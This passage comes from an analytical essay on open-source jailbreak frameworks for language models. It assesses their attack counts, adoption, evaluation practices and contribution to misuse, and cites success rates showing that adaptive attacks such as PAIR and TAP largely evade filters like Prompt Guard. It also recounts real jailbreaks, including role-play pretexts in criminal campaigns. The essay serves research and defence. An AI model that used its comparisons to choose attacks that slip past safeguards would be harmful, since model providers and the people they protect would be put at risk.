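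The count also depends on how a team organizes its software. CodeChameleon counts as a complete recipe in EasyJailbreak. PyRIT includes the same technique as a converter, so it is missing from the list of nine. PyRIT's translation and cipher converters also cover much of what two other EasyJailbreak recipes do. If the PyRIT team had packaged each of these converters as an attack, its total would have been higher with almost no change to what the software can do.

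In Shen and colleagues' table, PandaGuard leads in attacks, models and ways to connect to a model. However, AISafetyLab has more defences (16 to PandaGuard's 12), and JAILJUDGE, a benchmark for judges, has more judges (18 to PandaGuard's four).

The table's column for models mostly counts the models each team tested in its published work. It lists 10 for EasyJailbreak and one for AISafetyLab, though EasyJailbreak users can connect many others. The table also lists no defences for HarmBench, although the paper's text says that HarmBench implements "various attacks and defenses", and HarmBench does include its own training method as a defence.

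The OpenRT paper also wrongly lists HarmBench and PyRIT as text-only in its column for input type. HarmBench has several image attacks and 110 behaviours with images, and PyRIT's 2024 paper describes support for images and audio.

Wang and colleagues also rate how easy each framework is to configure and extend, and only OpenRT gets the top rating for both. A framework gets the top rating for configuration if users can set it up with YAML files. PandaGuard also uses them, but it isn't in the table. JailbreakBench gets the lowest rating for extensibility, which means it is "nearly impossible" to add to. Yet its developers accept new attacks and defences from anyone, and a new attack requires only a set of prompts and a few lines of code.

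These mistakes don't show that either team was dishonest. OpenRT probably has more attacks than the other frameworks, since correcting the errors would not erase its lead of 18. But the total doesn't show whether the attacks perform like the originals, still run on current models or find different weaknesses. Ten variations on role-play may reveal less about a model than one good multi-turn attack. A prospective user would learn much more from a list of named attacks, each with its reproduction gap and the date of its last successful run.

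## Did the frameworks standardize evaluation?

Zhou and colleagues put "Standardized Benchmarking" first among EasyJailbreak's advantages, and the *HarmBench* team likewise presents its work as a "standardized evaluation framework". Software of this kind could become a standard in three ways:

- Shared code means that many teams run their attacks with the same software. The evidence would be papers that name the framework, the version and the recipes they ran.
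- A shared protocol means that teams use the same queries, target models, judge and budget, so that readers can compare their numbers. The evidence would be separate teams that run the same test and get about the same result.
- An institutional reference is a test that regulators, standards bodies or AI developers require or routinely report. The evidence would be a rule or a safety report that names it.

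Teams can use the same software without following the same protocol or getting comparable results. Statisticians around the world use the programming language R, for example, but that doesn't make their results comparable. Two teams can also follow the same protocol with code they wrote separately.

### Stars and forks

The easiest figures to find are star and fork counts on GitHub, where the five best-known projects all keep their code. A star is a kind of bookmark, and a fork is a user's own copy of the code.

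| Project | Stars, spring 2024 | Stars, August or September 2025 | Forks, August or September 2025 | Later count of stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyJailbreak | 229 | 699 | 61 | 749 (November 2025) |
| JailbreakBench | – | 394 | 42 | 506 (February 2026) |
| HarmBench | – | – | – | 964 (May 2026) |
| PyRIT | – | 2,851 | 552 | 3,546 (April 2026) |
| garak | 736 | 5,149 | 554 | 6,741 (January 2026) |

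EasyJailbreak's stars tripled between about late April 2024, when Ecosyste.ms first counted them, and August 2025. By then it had more stars and forks than JailbreakBench. But garak grew faster. Ecosyste.ms recorded 736 stars for garak in March 2024, about three times EasyJailbreak's count a month later. By September 2025 garak had 5,149, more than seven times EasyJailbreak's count, according to Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/nvidia/garak*. PyRIT had about four times as many stars as EasyJailbreak in Ecosyste.ms' count dated 5 September 2025.

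Most of the later figures come from the tracking site SourcePulse's pages *EasyJailbreak by EasyJailbreak*, *jailbreakbench by JailbreakBench* and *garak by NVIDIA*. The PyRIT figure comes from PT-Edge, a similar site. Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak* lists about 10,000 stars and 99 contributors for garak, but the date of that count is unclear.

HarmBench's star count is harder to compare because it dates from May 2026, while EasyJailbreak's dates from November. EasyJailbreak gained 26 stars in the 30 days before its count. At that pace it would have had roughly 925 by late May, close to HarmBench's 964. HarmBench was gaining 28 a month, so the two projects probably attract similar interest.

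The lead of garak and PyRIT doesn't show that jailbreak researchers prefer them. Any company with a chatbot may want a scanner or a red-teaming kit, whereas relatively few people compare published attacks. PyRIT, by Lopez Munoz and colleagues, also has about one fork for every five stars, compared with one for every nine to twelve at the other projects. Many of its forks may belong to contributors, because outside programmers normally fork a project before proposing a change, and 90 people proposed changes to PyRIT in the year before the September 2025 count.

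The Linux Foundation, on a page about another AI safety tool, cautions that factors other than genuine engagement can influence star counts, and that people can inflate fork counts too. Star counts also rarely fall when people stop using a project, because few of them remove their stars.

### Downloads, dependents and citations

Ecosyste.ms lists 323 downloads of the JailbreakBench package in the month before 21 August 2025. That total is not the number of users, because the public log for Python packages adds an entry for every download, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. A researcher who installs the package once and uses it for a year adds one download, while an automated test that reinstalls it every night adds about 30 a month. Users who follow HarmBench's instructions copy the code from GitHub, so they would not appear in a package count.

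Some of the other figures clearly reflect missing data. PT-Edge shows no monthly downloads for PyRIT, apparently because it has not matched the project to any package. Ecosyste.ms lists no software that depends on PyRIT, but it tracks this Python project through a Go registry. Yet Microsoft's red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. The same catalogue gives JailbreakBench zero citations, although PandaGuard's main experiment uses its queries.

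Even a correct citation count would combine papers whose experiments used the software with papers that borrowed an idea from it or only listed it among earlier work. Only the first group is evidence of shared code, and finding those papers means reading each one's description of its experiments.

### Maintenance and hidden changes

EasyJailbreak's developers last changed the public code on 27 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. In November, SourcePulse found that nobody had proposed a change in the previous 30 days, but users had opened two new issues (bug reports or questions). It found the same numbers for HarmBench in May 2026, so some people were evidently still trying to use both.

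The PyRIT team accepted 616 proposed changes in about a year, while the JailbreakBench team accepted two. In the 30 days to 11 January 2026, programmers proposed 13 changes to garak and users opened 35 issues.

EasyJailbreak's repository is quiet, which should help keep results comparable across years, but the libraries it relies on continue to change. In spring 2024, its requirements allowed PyTorch 2.0 or later and any version of FastChat, which supplies chat templates for many models. Two people who install EasyJailbreak a year apart may therefore run the same recipe with different library versions. An update can change a template, and a different template can change an attack's success rate, as it did for AutoDAN in tests by Xu and colleagues.

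JailbreakBench sets tighter limits on library versions. It accepts only the 1.20 series of the library that connects to commercial models, and excludes future major versions of several others. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a library can still change within the permitted range.

The version of EasyJailbreak also matters. It had reached version 0.1.3 by April 2025, according to Safety CLI, a service that checks Python packages for vulnerabilities. The release notes mention inconsistent names that had made some scripts fail. Users can see when a script fails, but a changed template produces no error message. A paper that reports only "we used EasyJailbreak" leaves out information another team would need to repeat the test.

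### Citing EasyJailbreak and running it

Several papers discuss EasyJailbreak without showing that anyone ran it. Shen et al. and Wang et al. list it in tables comparing frameworks. Dou and Yang criticize its fixed control flow, but their experiments use other software.

*AutoJailbreak* (2024), a paper on how attacks and defences depend on one another, describes EasyJailbreak as 12 attacks in a framework similar to a genetic algorithm. It objects that benchmarks of this kind typically rely on existing attacks. Those attacks are not the strongest possible, so a model that resists them all may still be easy to break.

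This is a good objection to using EasyJailbreak's results as a measure of how safe a model is. It does less to weaken comparisons between attacks, since PAIR and GCG can be given the same test even if a stronger attack exists. It weakens comparisons between models more, because a developer can train a model to refuse well-known attacks, which may make it look much safer than a rival that is equally weak against new ones. OpenRT's results point to this danger, since old templates seldom worked on GPT-5.2 but some newer adaptive attacks usually did.

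The clearest documented use of EasyJailbreak is Zhou and colleagues' own experiment. Published papers probably understate how many other people use it, since students and company testers often have no reason to publish, and the issues filed on GitHub suggest that it has other users. But unpublished use can't standardize the numbers that researchers compare.

### Why later teams wrote new code

AISafetyLab, PandaGuard, TeleAI-Safety and OpenRT each introduced a new framework, although their attacks overlap heavily with EasyJailbreak's. OpenRT did so even though it comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-developed EasyJailbreak and had as much reason as any institution to extend the old code.

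The licence doesn't seem to have stood in the way. An archived copy of the repository of Wang and colleagues shows that OpenRT uses the GNU Affero General Public License, which allows developers to combine their code with code under EasyJailbreak's licence. (The same copy shows 200 stars, seven forks and three contributors.)

Later teams had good technical reasons to build new frameworks rather than extend EasyJailbreak. EasyJailbreak's recipes send single text messages, mostly one after another, whereas OpenRT's team wanted images, long conversations and many parallel calls. AISafetyLab's team wanted defences. Academic incentives probably also played a part, since researchers can publish a paper about a new framework but usually not about a repair to an old one.

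*Jailbreak Foundry* tries to share more of the software between attacks. Besides the fixed form for attack modules, it has a common layer that formats prompts, reads responses and counts tokens for all models. If two attacks give different results, formatting is therefore less likely to be the reason than if they ran in separate programs. But the system is another harness, released almost two years after EasyJailbreak, and anyone who adopts it has to leave the older ones.

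EasyJailbreak may have influenced how other framework teams think about attacks, since AISafetyLab's four-part scheme resembles EasyJailbreak's, although GPTFuzzer deserves some of the credit. But describing attacks in similar terms doesn't make the frameworks' success rates comparable.

### Queries and judges travel further than code

Researchers have been much more willing to share queries. Zhou, Xu, Nguyen, Bugnot and their colleagues used AdvBench in their experiments, as did *Jailbreak Foundry*. AISafetyLab, OpenRT and AJAR all take requests from HarmBench, while PandaGuard takes its 100 requests from JailbreakBench. A list of queries is a text file, so a team can use it with any code.

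HarmBench's judge has also spread beyond its original harness. On the model-hosting site Hugging Face, *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench* lists 13,500 downloads for the main classifier, 1,050 for a smaller version, and 41 for the version that handles requests with images, apparently in one month. Like package downloads, these figures include repeated and automated ones. But there is other evidence that the classifier has spread, since Beyer and colleagues used it on millions of responses and Chen and colleagues included it among their 19 judges.

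AdvBench, HarmBench's requests and HarmBench's judge are arguably standards, though each covers only part of a test. A team that takes queries from HarmBench often changes other parts of the test. AISafetyLab and OpenRT, for example, each use a different judge, so a reader who sees "HarmBench" in both papers could wrongly assume that the results are comparable.

The reverse problem arises when researchers use a judge outside the benchmark it was trained for, as JailbreakBench did with HarmBench's classifier in its comparison. Teams that use the same judge share its errors as well as its criterion.

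JailbreakBench comes closest to a full protocol. Its website has separate leaderboards for open and closed models, and all entries follow the same rules. These rules make the leaderboard's numbers comparable, but PandaGuard's team didn't adopt them. It took only the queries, which were easy to reuse, and chose its own models, judges and threshold.

### Institutions and their own tests

Microsoft is a well-documented example of institutional use. Its red team began writing the scripts that became PyRIT in 2022, and the toolkit that Lopez Munoz and colleagues describe now automates the more tedious parts of the team's work but does not replace manual testing. Because Microsoft built PyRIT itself, this use does not show that any outside body has accepted it as a standard.

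NVIDIA maintains garak, a scanner by Derczynski and colleagues. According to the project's website, many companies have built successful products on it. This is plausible because garak's Apache licence lets companies include it in closed commercial products. By contrast, a company that distributed a product incorporating EasyJailbreak would have to offer the source code under the same GNU licence. PyRIT and JailbreakBench use the MIT licence, which is also permissive. EasyJailbreak's licence matters little to academics, but it gives businesses a practical reason not to build on it.

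In China, Tencent's security researchers built their jailbreak harness on DeepTeam rather than EasyJailbreak. The company's test data does include prompts from JADE, an earlier Fudan project.

China's national standard for generative AI influenced TeleAI-Safety's risk categories. This doesn't mean that Chinese authorities have adopted or recognize the framework, or that a good score on it would satisfy them.

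MLCommons, the industry consortium, wrote its own scoring rules for its 2026 jailbreak benchmark. An institution that wants companies to accept its results has good reason to do this, because it has to define a violation precisely, defend that definition to companies that fail, and control when it changes. EasyJailbreak could run such a test but not define one by itself, because it leaves the choice of judge to the user.

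### From common code to comparable results

The argument that frameworks standardized evaluation has three steps:

1. Many teams run attacks with a common framework.
2. Teams that share a framework also share its settings, including the queries, judge and budget.
3. Teams that share these settings get results that readers can compare.

There is a good case that the frameworks helped standardize evaluation. EasyJailbreak saved researchers from rebuilding a dozen attacks and came with a default for nearly every setting. Many users never change defaults, so they end up with the same settings without being required to use them. The package also made it practical for one team to produce a table of 110 results, all on AdvBench with the same final judge. Later framework papers present similar tables, and several take their queries from the same few lists. Evaluation could easily have become more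 fragmented as the number of attacks grew.

The evidence is strongest for the last step, at least within a single experiment. In EasyJailbreak's test against GPT-4, Cipher succeeded on 75% of the queries and ICA on 1%. Both attacks faced the same final judge, and no plausible difference in budget would explain a gap that large, so it is reasonable to conclude that Cipher was the better attack on that model. Smaller gaps are less conclusive because Zhou and colleagues kept the settings from each attack's own paper.

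Sharing code did much less to standardize settings. EasyJailbreak's 12 recipes use five different judges. By default, the GCG recipe checks only how the response begins, while the PAIR recipe uses a language model to grade the whole response. Their success rates therefore measure different things, even though both come from the same package. To compare them, a user would have to rescore both sets of responses with one judge, as Zhou and colleagues did.

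Even the official examples for PAIR use different attacking models. In the README, Vicuna writes the prompts and GPT-4 is the target, while the paper's example reverses these roles. Users who change only the target will therefore have different attacking models depending on which example they copied. Xu and colleagues ran PAIR with both Vicuna and GPT-4 as the attacking model and found that the choice matters a great deal.

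The claim that many teams share a framework is also weak, because many wrote their own. This matters because separate programs can give very different results. EasyJailbreak and *Jailbreak Foundry* differ by 44 percentage points on PAIR against GPT-4.

Researchers have continued to complain about inconsistent evaluation. In April 2024, Chao and colleagues wrote that there was no clear standard of practice, that papers computed costs and success rates in incomparable ways, and that much of the work was not reproducible. In May 2026, *The Art of the Jailbreak* still described most jailbreak research as relying on handcrafted templates and inconsistent evaluation procedures. Both papers introduce a remedy, which gives the researchers some incentive to emphasize the problem. The remedy in *The Art of the Jailbreak* includes OPTIMUS, a two-dimensional metric meant to capture what a binary success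 rate misses. OPTIMUS may well be more informative, but it also adds another way to score an attack.

It would be fairly easy to test directly whether a framework standardizes evaluation. Several teams could separately use it to run PAIR on the same open model, guided only by the framework's name and public documentation, much as chemists send the same sample to several laboratories to see how closely their measurements agree. If each team drew its own 100 queries and the true success rate were 50%, any two teams' results would usually differ by no more than about 14 points through chance alone. Much larger differences would mean that the framework leaves important settings unspecified. The teams could then repeat the test with a written protocol that fixes the library versions, attacking model, budget and judge, and see how much the differences shrink.

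## Did the frameworks lower the barrier to attack?

A toolkit such as EasyJailbreak saves work for anyone who wants to run a published attack, whether to test a model or misuse it. How much it helps someone with harmful aims depends on what was stopping them before. The main obstacles are skill, time, money and access.

An attacker has to know how to get past a model's safeguards and understand the subject well enough to use the model's answers. Anthropic makes this distinction in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. EasyJailbreak reduces how much a user needs to know about jailbreaks, since they can run the PAIR attack without understanding how it works. It doesn't help them tell whether malicious code will work.

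The frameworks mostly save programming time. The software is free, but users still have to pay for model calls or graphics processors, and attacks that search for a working prompt can take hundreds of hours of computing. EasyJailbreak also doesn't provide access to a model, so users need an account, a key or downloaded weights, and a provider can close an account that looks suspicious.

Anthropic's draft rates each jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is the number of harmful tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and discoverability is how easily someone can obtain it. A public toolkit mainly affects the last two. Capability gain depends on the target model and on what else attackers can use. If a jailbreak adds no capability, Anthropic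 stops scoring and gives it the lowest rating, even if anyone could find and run it.

EasyJailbreak is certainly easy to find. Ecosyste.ms shows it in at least four public lists of security tools, including one for offensive security.

### From easier attacks to greater harm

It is a fairly modest claim that toolkits made attacks easier to run. A much stronger claim is that the world would be safer if nobody had released them. This requires five premises:

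1. Packaging published attacks reduces the effort of running them.
2. The packaged attacks work on models that companies have deployed.
3. People with harmful aims use the toolkits.
4. A successful attack gives these people something harmful that they couldn't get another way.
5. Attackers gain more from the toolkits than defenders do.

A weakness in any of them weakens the conclusion.

### How much effort packaging saves

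The developers' own statements are good evidence that packaging attacks in a framework reduces effort. Zhou and colleagues advertise EasyJailbreak as lowering the barrier to developing new attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* acknowledges in its impact statement that reducing engineering work "may lower the barrier for misuse" because it makes attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale.

*Jailbreak Foundry* also gives some idea of how much code a shared framework saves. For the 22 attacks with usable original code, the originals contained 22,714 lines and the rebuilt modules 9,549, or 58% fewer. ReNeLLM shrank from 2,081 lines to 390. Most of the code saved had served only one paper's test setup. However, attackers can download the original code instead of writing it, so the practical saving for them is that one installation and one interface work for every attack.

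The frameworks may have lowered the barrier to attack even though the attacks were already public, often with code. Eight of the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* had no usable code, so its modules may be the first versions of them that many people can run. Zhou and colleagues justified EasyJailbreak partly by pointing out that missing source code made attacks slow and error-prone to rebuild. This was presumably an obstacle for attackers as well as researchers, so EasyJailbreak's developers can't rely too heavily on the argument that the attacks were already public.

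EasyJailbreak probably saved people the most effort in the first year or so after its 2024 release, before capable AI agents were widely available. The coding agents in *Jailbreak Foundry* took less than half an hour on average to turn a paper into a working attack, and an attacker could give an agent the same job. Attackers may not need a published method at all. Group-IB, a security company, cites a 2026 study in *Nature Communications* in which large reasoning models jailbroke other AI systems with a 97% success rate and no human help.

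### Do the packaged attacks work on deployed models?

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany ran 17 attacks on nine models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. They wrote or collected 160 forbidden questions in 16 categories derived from five companies' usage policies, and used GPT-4-Turbo to judge the answers. They also tested eight defences, first one at a time and then all together.

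The table gives average success rates for some of the attacks without a defence, with the Prompt Guard filter, and with all eight defences.

| Attack | In EasyJailbreak | Uses a seed | No defence | Prompt Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | No | Yes | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | Yes | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | Yes | Yes | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | Yes | No | 57% | 12% | 2% |
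| TAP | Yes | No | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| PAIR | Yes | No | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| DrAttack | No | No | 63% | 57% | 36% |

Without a defence, LAA succeeded on every question against three of the models, including DeepSeek-V3. Prompt Guard reduced LAA's success rate to zero. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks built from a fixed set of seeds produce similar prompts, which a filter can learn to recognize. PAIR and TAP generate more varied and natural prompts, so Prompt Guard hardly affected them.

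This suggests that a company can cheaply block several of the attacks in EasyJailbreak, but not all of them. AISafetyLab's results for Prompt Guard are consistent with this, but TeleAI-Safety found that LAA worked almost as well with the filter as without it. The filter's effect may therefore depend on how a company sets it up, and an attacker who knows about it may be able to adapt.

The last column makes the defences look better than they would be in practice. One of the eight, Erase, appears to be the same method as Erase and Check, which refused nearly all the harmless prompts in a difficult set in AISafetyLab's test. A company with paying customers could hardly use it. Chu and colleagues measured how many attacks got through, so their results don't show how often ordinary users would be refused. A realistic figure for PAIR is probably between 16% and 56%.

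The undefended success rates also include questions that needed no attack. When Chu and colleagues simply asked the forbidden questions, the models answered 42% of them on average. Six of the categories, such as political campaigning and impersonation, had rates of 78% to 94% without any attack. The models were much more careful with dangerous subjects:

| Category | Asked directly | Average under attack |
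|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 3% | 42% |
| Terrorist content | 8% | 37% |
| Malicious software | 15% | 47% |
| Political activities | 86% | 70% |

Attacks thus made the biggest difference where misuse would matter most. They lowered the rate on political questions and, on Llama 3.1, in some other categories. Chu and colleagues think strongly trained models may refuse because of the jailbreak text itself, even when they would have answered the question without it.

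A toolkit also has to work better than a prompt copied from a website if it is to lower the barrier. AIM, the old role-play template, had an average success rate of 62% without defences, almost as high as PAIR's. But AIM never worked on the Llama 3 and 3.1 models, while PAIR succeeded 46% of the time on Llama 3 and 41% on Llama 3.1. A toolkit therefore added little against poorly defended models but a lot against some better-defended ones. OpenRT's later tests fit this pattern, as fixed templates lost effectiveness but adaptive attacks often worked.

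### Monitoring and banned accounts

Benchmarks usually let an attack try as often as its settings allow. A provider can refuse individual requests and also close an account that shows a suspicious pattern. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators had identified them.

This makes automated search riskier, because it saves human effort by sending many prompts, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of completing all 25 of PAIR's default attempts without a ban is 0.95²⁵, or 28%. If the risk is only 1% per attempt, the chance is 78%. The true risk is unknown and probably varies a lot with the query.

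Attackers can often replace a banned account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Check Point Research (2026) found that people on crime forums were exploring models they could run on their own machines, partly to avoid moderation and bans. Monitoring still makes it harder and riskier for attackers to use a provider's best model.

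Providers can also block a specific technique once they learn of it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to make the company's Claude Fable 5 model identify software vulnerabilities despite safeguards meant to prevent this. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users on 12 June. By the end of the month, it had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but that also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

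A static package loses value when a provider makes such changes, unless its maintainers keep up. EasyJailbreak's public code last changed in March 2025, so its older prompts are unlikely to work against a well-monitored service now. Its adaptive methods could stay effective longer, since PAIR writes new prompts for each target. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

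### Looking for the toolkits in real attacks

Web searches for misuse of EasyJailbreak, garak or PyRIT turn up no threat report that names any of them. Police and court files may contain cases that such searches miss.

Plenty of evidence shows that criminals jailbreak models by other means. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) examined records from the attackers' servers after an intrusion into systems linked to the Mexican government. The records contained jailbreak attempts and repeatedly reworded prompts, and the campaign collected about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data. In a suspected state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025, the operators used a simple role-play, telling Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

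Evidence from forums mostly supports the same conclusion. Check Point Research found that unstructured prompting was still the main approach there. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) draws on more than 7,400 posts from underground forums and Telegram channels. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* describes attackers sharing ready-made prompts and step-by-step instructions, which appeal to people with little technical skill. In June 2026, the security company ZeroFox reported a forum member's claim that sellers offered cheap jailbreak prompts through Telegram.

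Some criminals are becoming more systematic about jailbreaking. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens describes users on forums, Telegram and GitHub experimenting with automatic retries, tests on several models and repeatable workflows between July 2025 and July 2026. A jailbreak framework can do all of these things. Group-IB states that criminals sell subscriptions to reusable jailbreak frameworks, but it doesn't name the products. These products could contain code from an academic toolkit, or their makers could have written all the code themselves.

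The absence of EasyJailbreak from threat reports is some evidence that criminals rarely use it, because threat analysts name public software when they find it. Anthropic, for example, names PentAGI, a freely available framework that uses AI agents for offensive security work, and says such frameworks reproduce much of the machinery behind the autonomous attacks it documented in November 2025. It also names a public tool that one criminal used to search for passwords and keys in mobile apps. However, PentAGI helps people attack other computer systems, so its appearance in a threat report doesn't show that criminals use jailbreaking toolkits.

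The lack of reported cases is strong evidence only if analysts would recognize the use of a jailbreak toolkit. A provider sees the prompts that reach its model, but not the name of the program that wrote them. Analysts might recognize a well-known template, but a prompt from PAIR can look like something a person typed. If the attack runs on a downloaded model, the provider sees nothing.

Suppose criminals used a public toolkit in five of the operations that analysts described. If the analysts had a 50% chance of recognizing and naming it each time, the chance that they would never name it would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they had only a 10% chance each time, it would be about 59%.

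Flashpoint adds that most malicious AI development happens in closed forums and encrypted chats, which public security feeds don't cover. The company sells intelligence from such places, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is plausible. Many of the other accounts also come from firms that sell protection against the threats they describe. That interest would normally lead them to report more misuse, so it doesn't explain why they don't mention EasyJailbreak.

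Widespread criminal use of the academic toolkits therefore looks unlikely, but the evidence can't rule out occasional or hidden use. It also can't show whether anyone learned a method from EasyJailbreak's code and then wrote a private version.

### What a jailbreak adds to other sources

An attacker who gets a forbidden answer hasn't necessarily gained anything. The additional harm depends on a comparison:

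capability gain = what the jailbroken model makes possible − what the best alternative makes possible

The alternative to a jailbroken model may be a search engine, ordinary hacking software or another model. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, because no other tool could find the vulnerability. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating, even though the model's answer would be the same.

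The Fable 5 case is a real example of why a successful jailbreak of a powerful model doesn't prove that the attacker gained anything from it. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every other model that Anthropic tested could do this too, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the incident, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

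For many purposes the best alternative is an open-weight model without safeguards. Anyone can download the weights and train the model to stop refusing, or download a version that someone else has already changed. Such a model needs no jailbreak, and no provider can monitor its use or close the user's account. ReliaQuest found forum threads ranking uncensored models, and concluded that many criminals accept a weaker model if it is reliable and under their control. In BI.ZONE's study, 22% of the posts were about uncensored models.

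Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* suggests that criminals aren't fully satisfied with these models, so jailbreaks still matter. At the end of 2025, Trend Micro found that the criminal market was settling around services that jailbreak commercial models, even though sellers kept claiming to offer uncensored alternatives. A commercial model may be more capable, or simply cheaper than running a large model at home. The two accounts can both be right, because writing a convincing scam e-mail takes a much less capable model than breaking into a bank.

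A jailbreak would still matter to attackers who need a model better than any open one and can't easily get past its safeguards themselves. A toolkit would help them most if it worked on the best-defended systems, but old packaged attacks are least reliable there. A strong but poorly defended model would be more useful to them. DeepSeek-V3, a strong model for its time, had the highest average attack success rate in the test by Chu and colleagues, at 75%. However, its weights were public, so a well-equipped attacker could have removed its safeguards instead.

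The quality of the answers matters too. BI.ZONE found that code from jailbroken models usually contained errors and failed to run, although skilled attackers could combine usable fragments into something that worked. A novice with a toolkit can get the same fragments but may not have the skill to repair them. Jailbreak benchmarks don't settle how useful the answers are to attackers. Chu and colleagues write that they lacked the expertise to assess the harmful answers properly or compare them with what other sources offer. Their confidence that jailbreaks make harmful answers much easier to produce is reasonable, but using those answers to cause harm is harder than producing them.

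Accounts of real misuse changed during 2026. In February, Google wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence campaigns gain breakthrough capabilities from AI. By September, Anthropic was describing small groups and individuals who ran campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. The two companies see different users, which may explain part of the change. Almost all the cases Anthropic described involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved its stronger Fable or Mythos class. However, Fable 5 had been available for less than three months, and the account covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

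These cases show that AI itself can give attackers a large advantage, but they don't show how much of it came from jailbreaks, let alone from jailbreak toolkits. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. If one model refuses a task, they may simply take it to another.

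### What defenders gain

Defenders have more reason than attackers to value a toolkit. An attacker needs only one method that works, but a company preparing to release a model has to try many methods on many queries and repeat the tests after every update. Having all the attacks behind one interface helps the company each time.

Microsoft's red team, which uses PyRIT regularly, is the clearest example of defensive use. The company reported that PyRIT had cut one exercise on a Copilot product from weeks to hours. HarmBench's training method also uses an attack for defense, and a company choosing a filter could draw on the tests in AISafetyLab and *JailbreakRadar*.

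Most of this evidence concerns tools other than EasyJailbreak. Published accounts of companies using it before a release are hard to find. EasyJailbreak probably helps defenders more indirectly, through later frameworks that combine many of the same attacks with defences.

Finding a weakness helps only if somebody fixes it. Anthropic could train a new classifier within weeks because it runs Fable 5 on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw downloaded copies, so an attack on them may keep working for years. Small companies that build products on such models could use a toolkit to choose a filter, but they may have nobody to run the tests. An attacker who reads the same results can act on them without a similar delay.

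The Fable 5 case also shows that defenders can learn about a jailbreak without a public toolkit. Amazon's researchers found the problem, and Anthropic worked with them and the government on a fix. Such private reports give the developer a head start, but they depend on somebody looking for the weakness, which toolkits allow more people to do.

Nobody seems to have measured the gains to attackers and defenders on a common scale. Chu and colleagues "firmly believe" that the benefits of their study outweigh what they call a relatively minor increase in risk, but they don't estimate either. Far more defensive uses than attacks have been documented, although defenders have more reason than attackers to publicize their use of a toolkit. If few criminals use the academic toolkits, even modest defensive benefits would outweigh the harm. The benefits are more likely to outweigh the harm for PyRIT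 and garak, which many security teams use. EasyJailbreak may have helped neither side much.

### What the teams said and what they released

In their ethics statement, Zhou and colleagues support responsible disclosure, in which researchers give developers time to fix a weakness before publishing it. They also promise monitoring and updates in response to new threats. They don't name any developer they contacted or give a date of contact. They made the code public some weeks before the paper appeared, and released their result files and a website with example jailbreaks alongside the paper.

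Giving developers advance notice of the methods would have achieved little, because the methods were already public. Advance notice of the results could have mattered more, since a developer would want to know which prompts worked on its model before everyone else did. The website and result files therefore fit the statement less well than the framework code does. Visitors to the website can see what a successful attack looks like without installing the software.

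Other teams, such as those behind JADE and GuidedBench, did not make their full datasets freely available. Chu and colleagues promised to share their findings with the companies and groups behind the models, and named six of them, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. *Jailbreak Foundry* calls for responsible release in general terms, but its code is public.

HarmBench's team released its attacks and their prompts together with its training defence. Derczynski and colleagues present garak mainly as protection, and give the use of language models in scams and misinformation as one reason to care about the models' security. Microsoft also presents PyRIT mainly as protection, and released it as a library to encourage companies to adopt it. Neither tool's licence prevents attackers from using it.

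A team releasing a toolkit could sort its parts by how much each would help an attacker. Code for an old attack that anyone can already download adds little risk. The first working code for an attack previously described only in a paper adds more, and so does a file of new prompts that work on a current model. The team could give those prompts to the model's developer first and publish the success rates immediately. Other researchers would then have to wait to check the results in full, which is a drawback in a field where many published rates have proved hard to reproduce.
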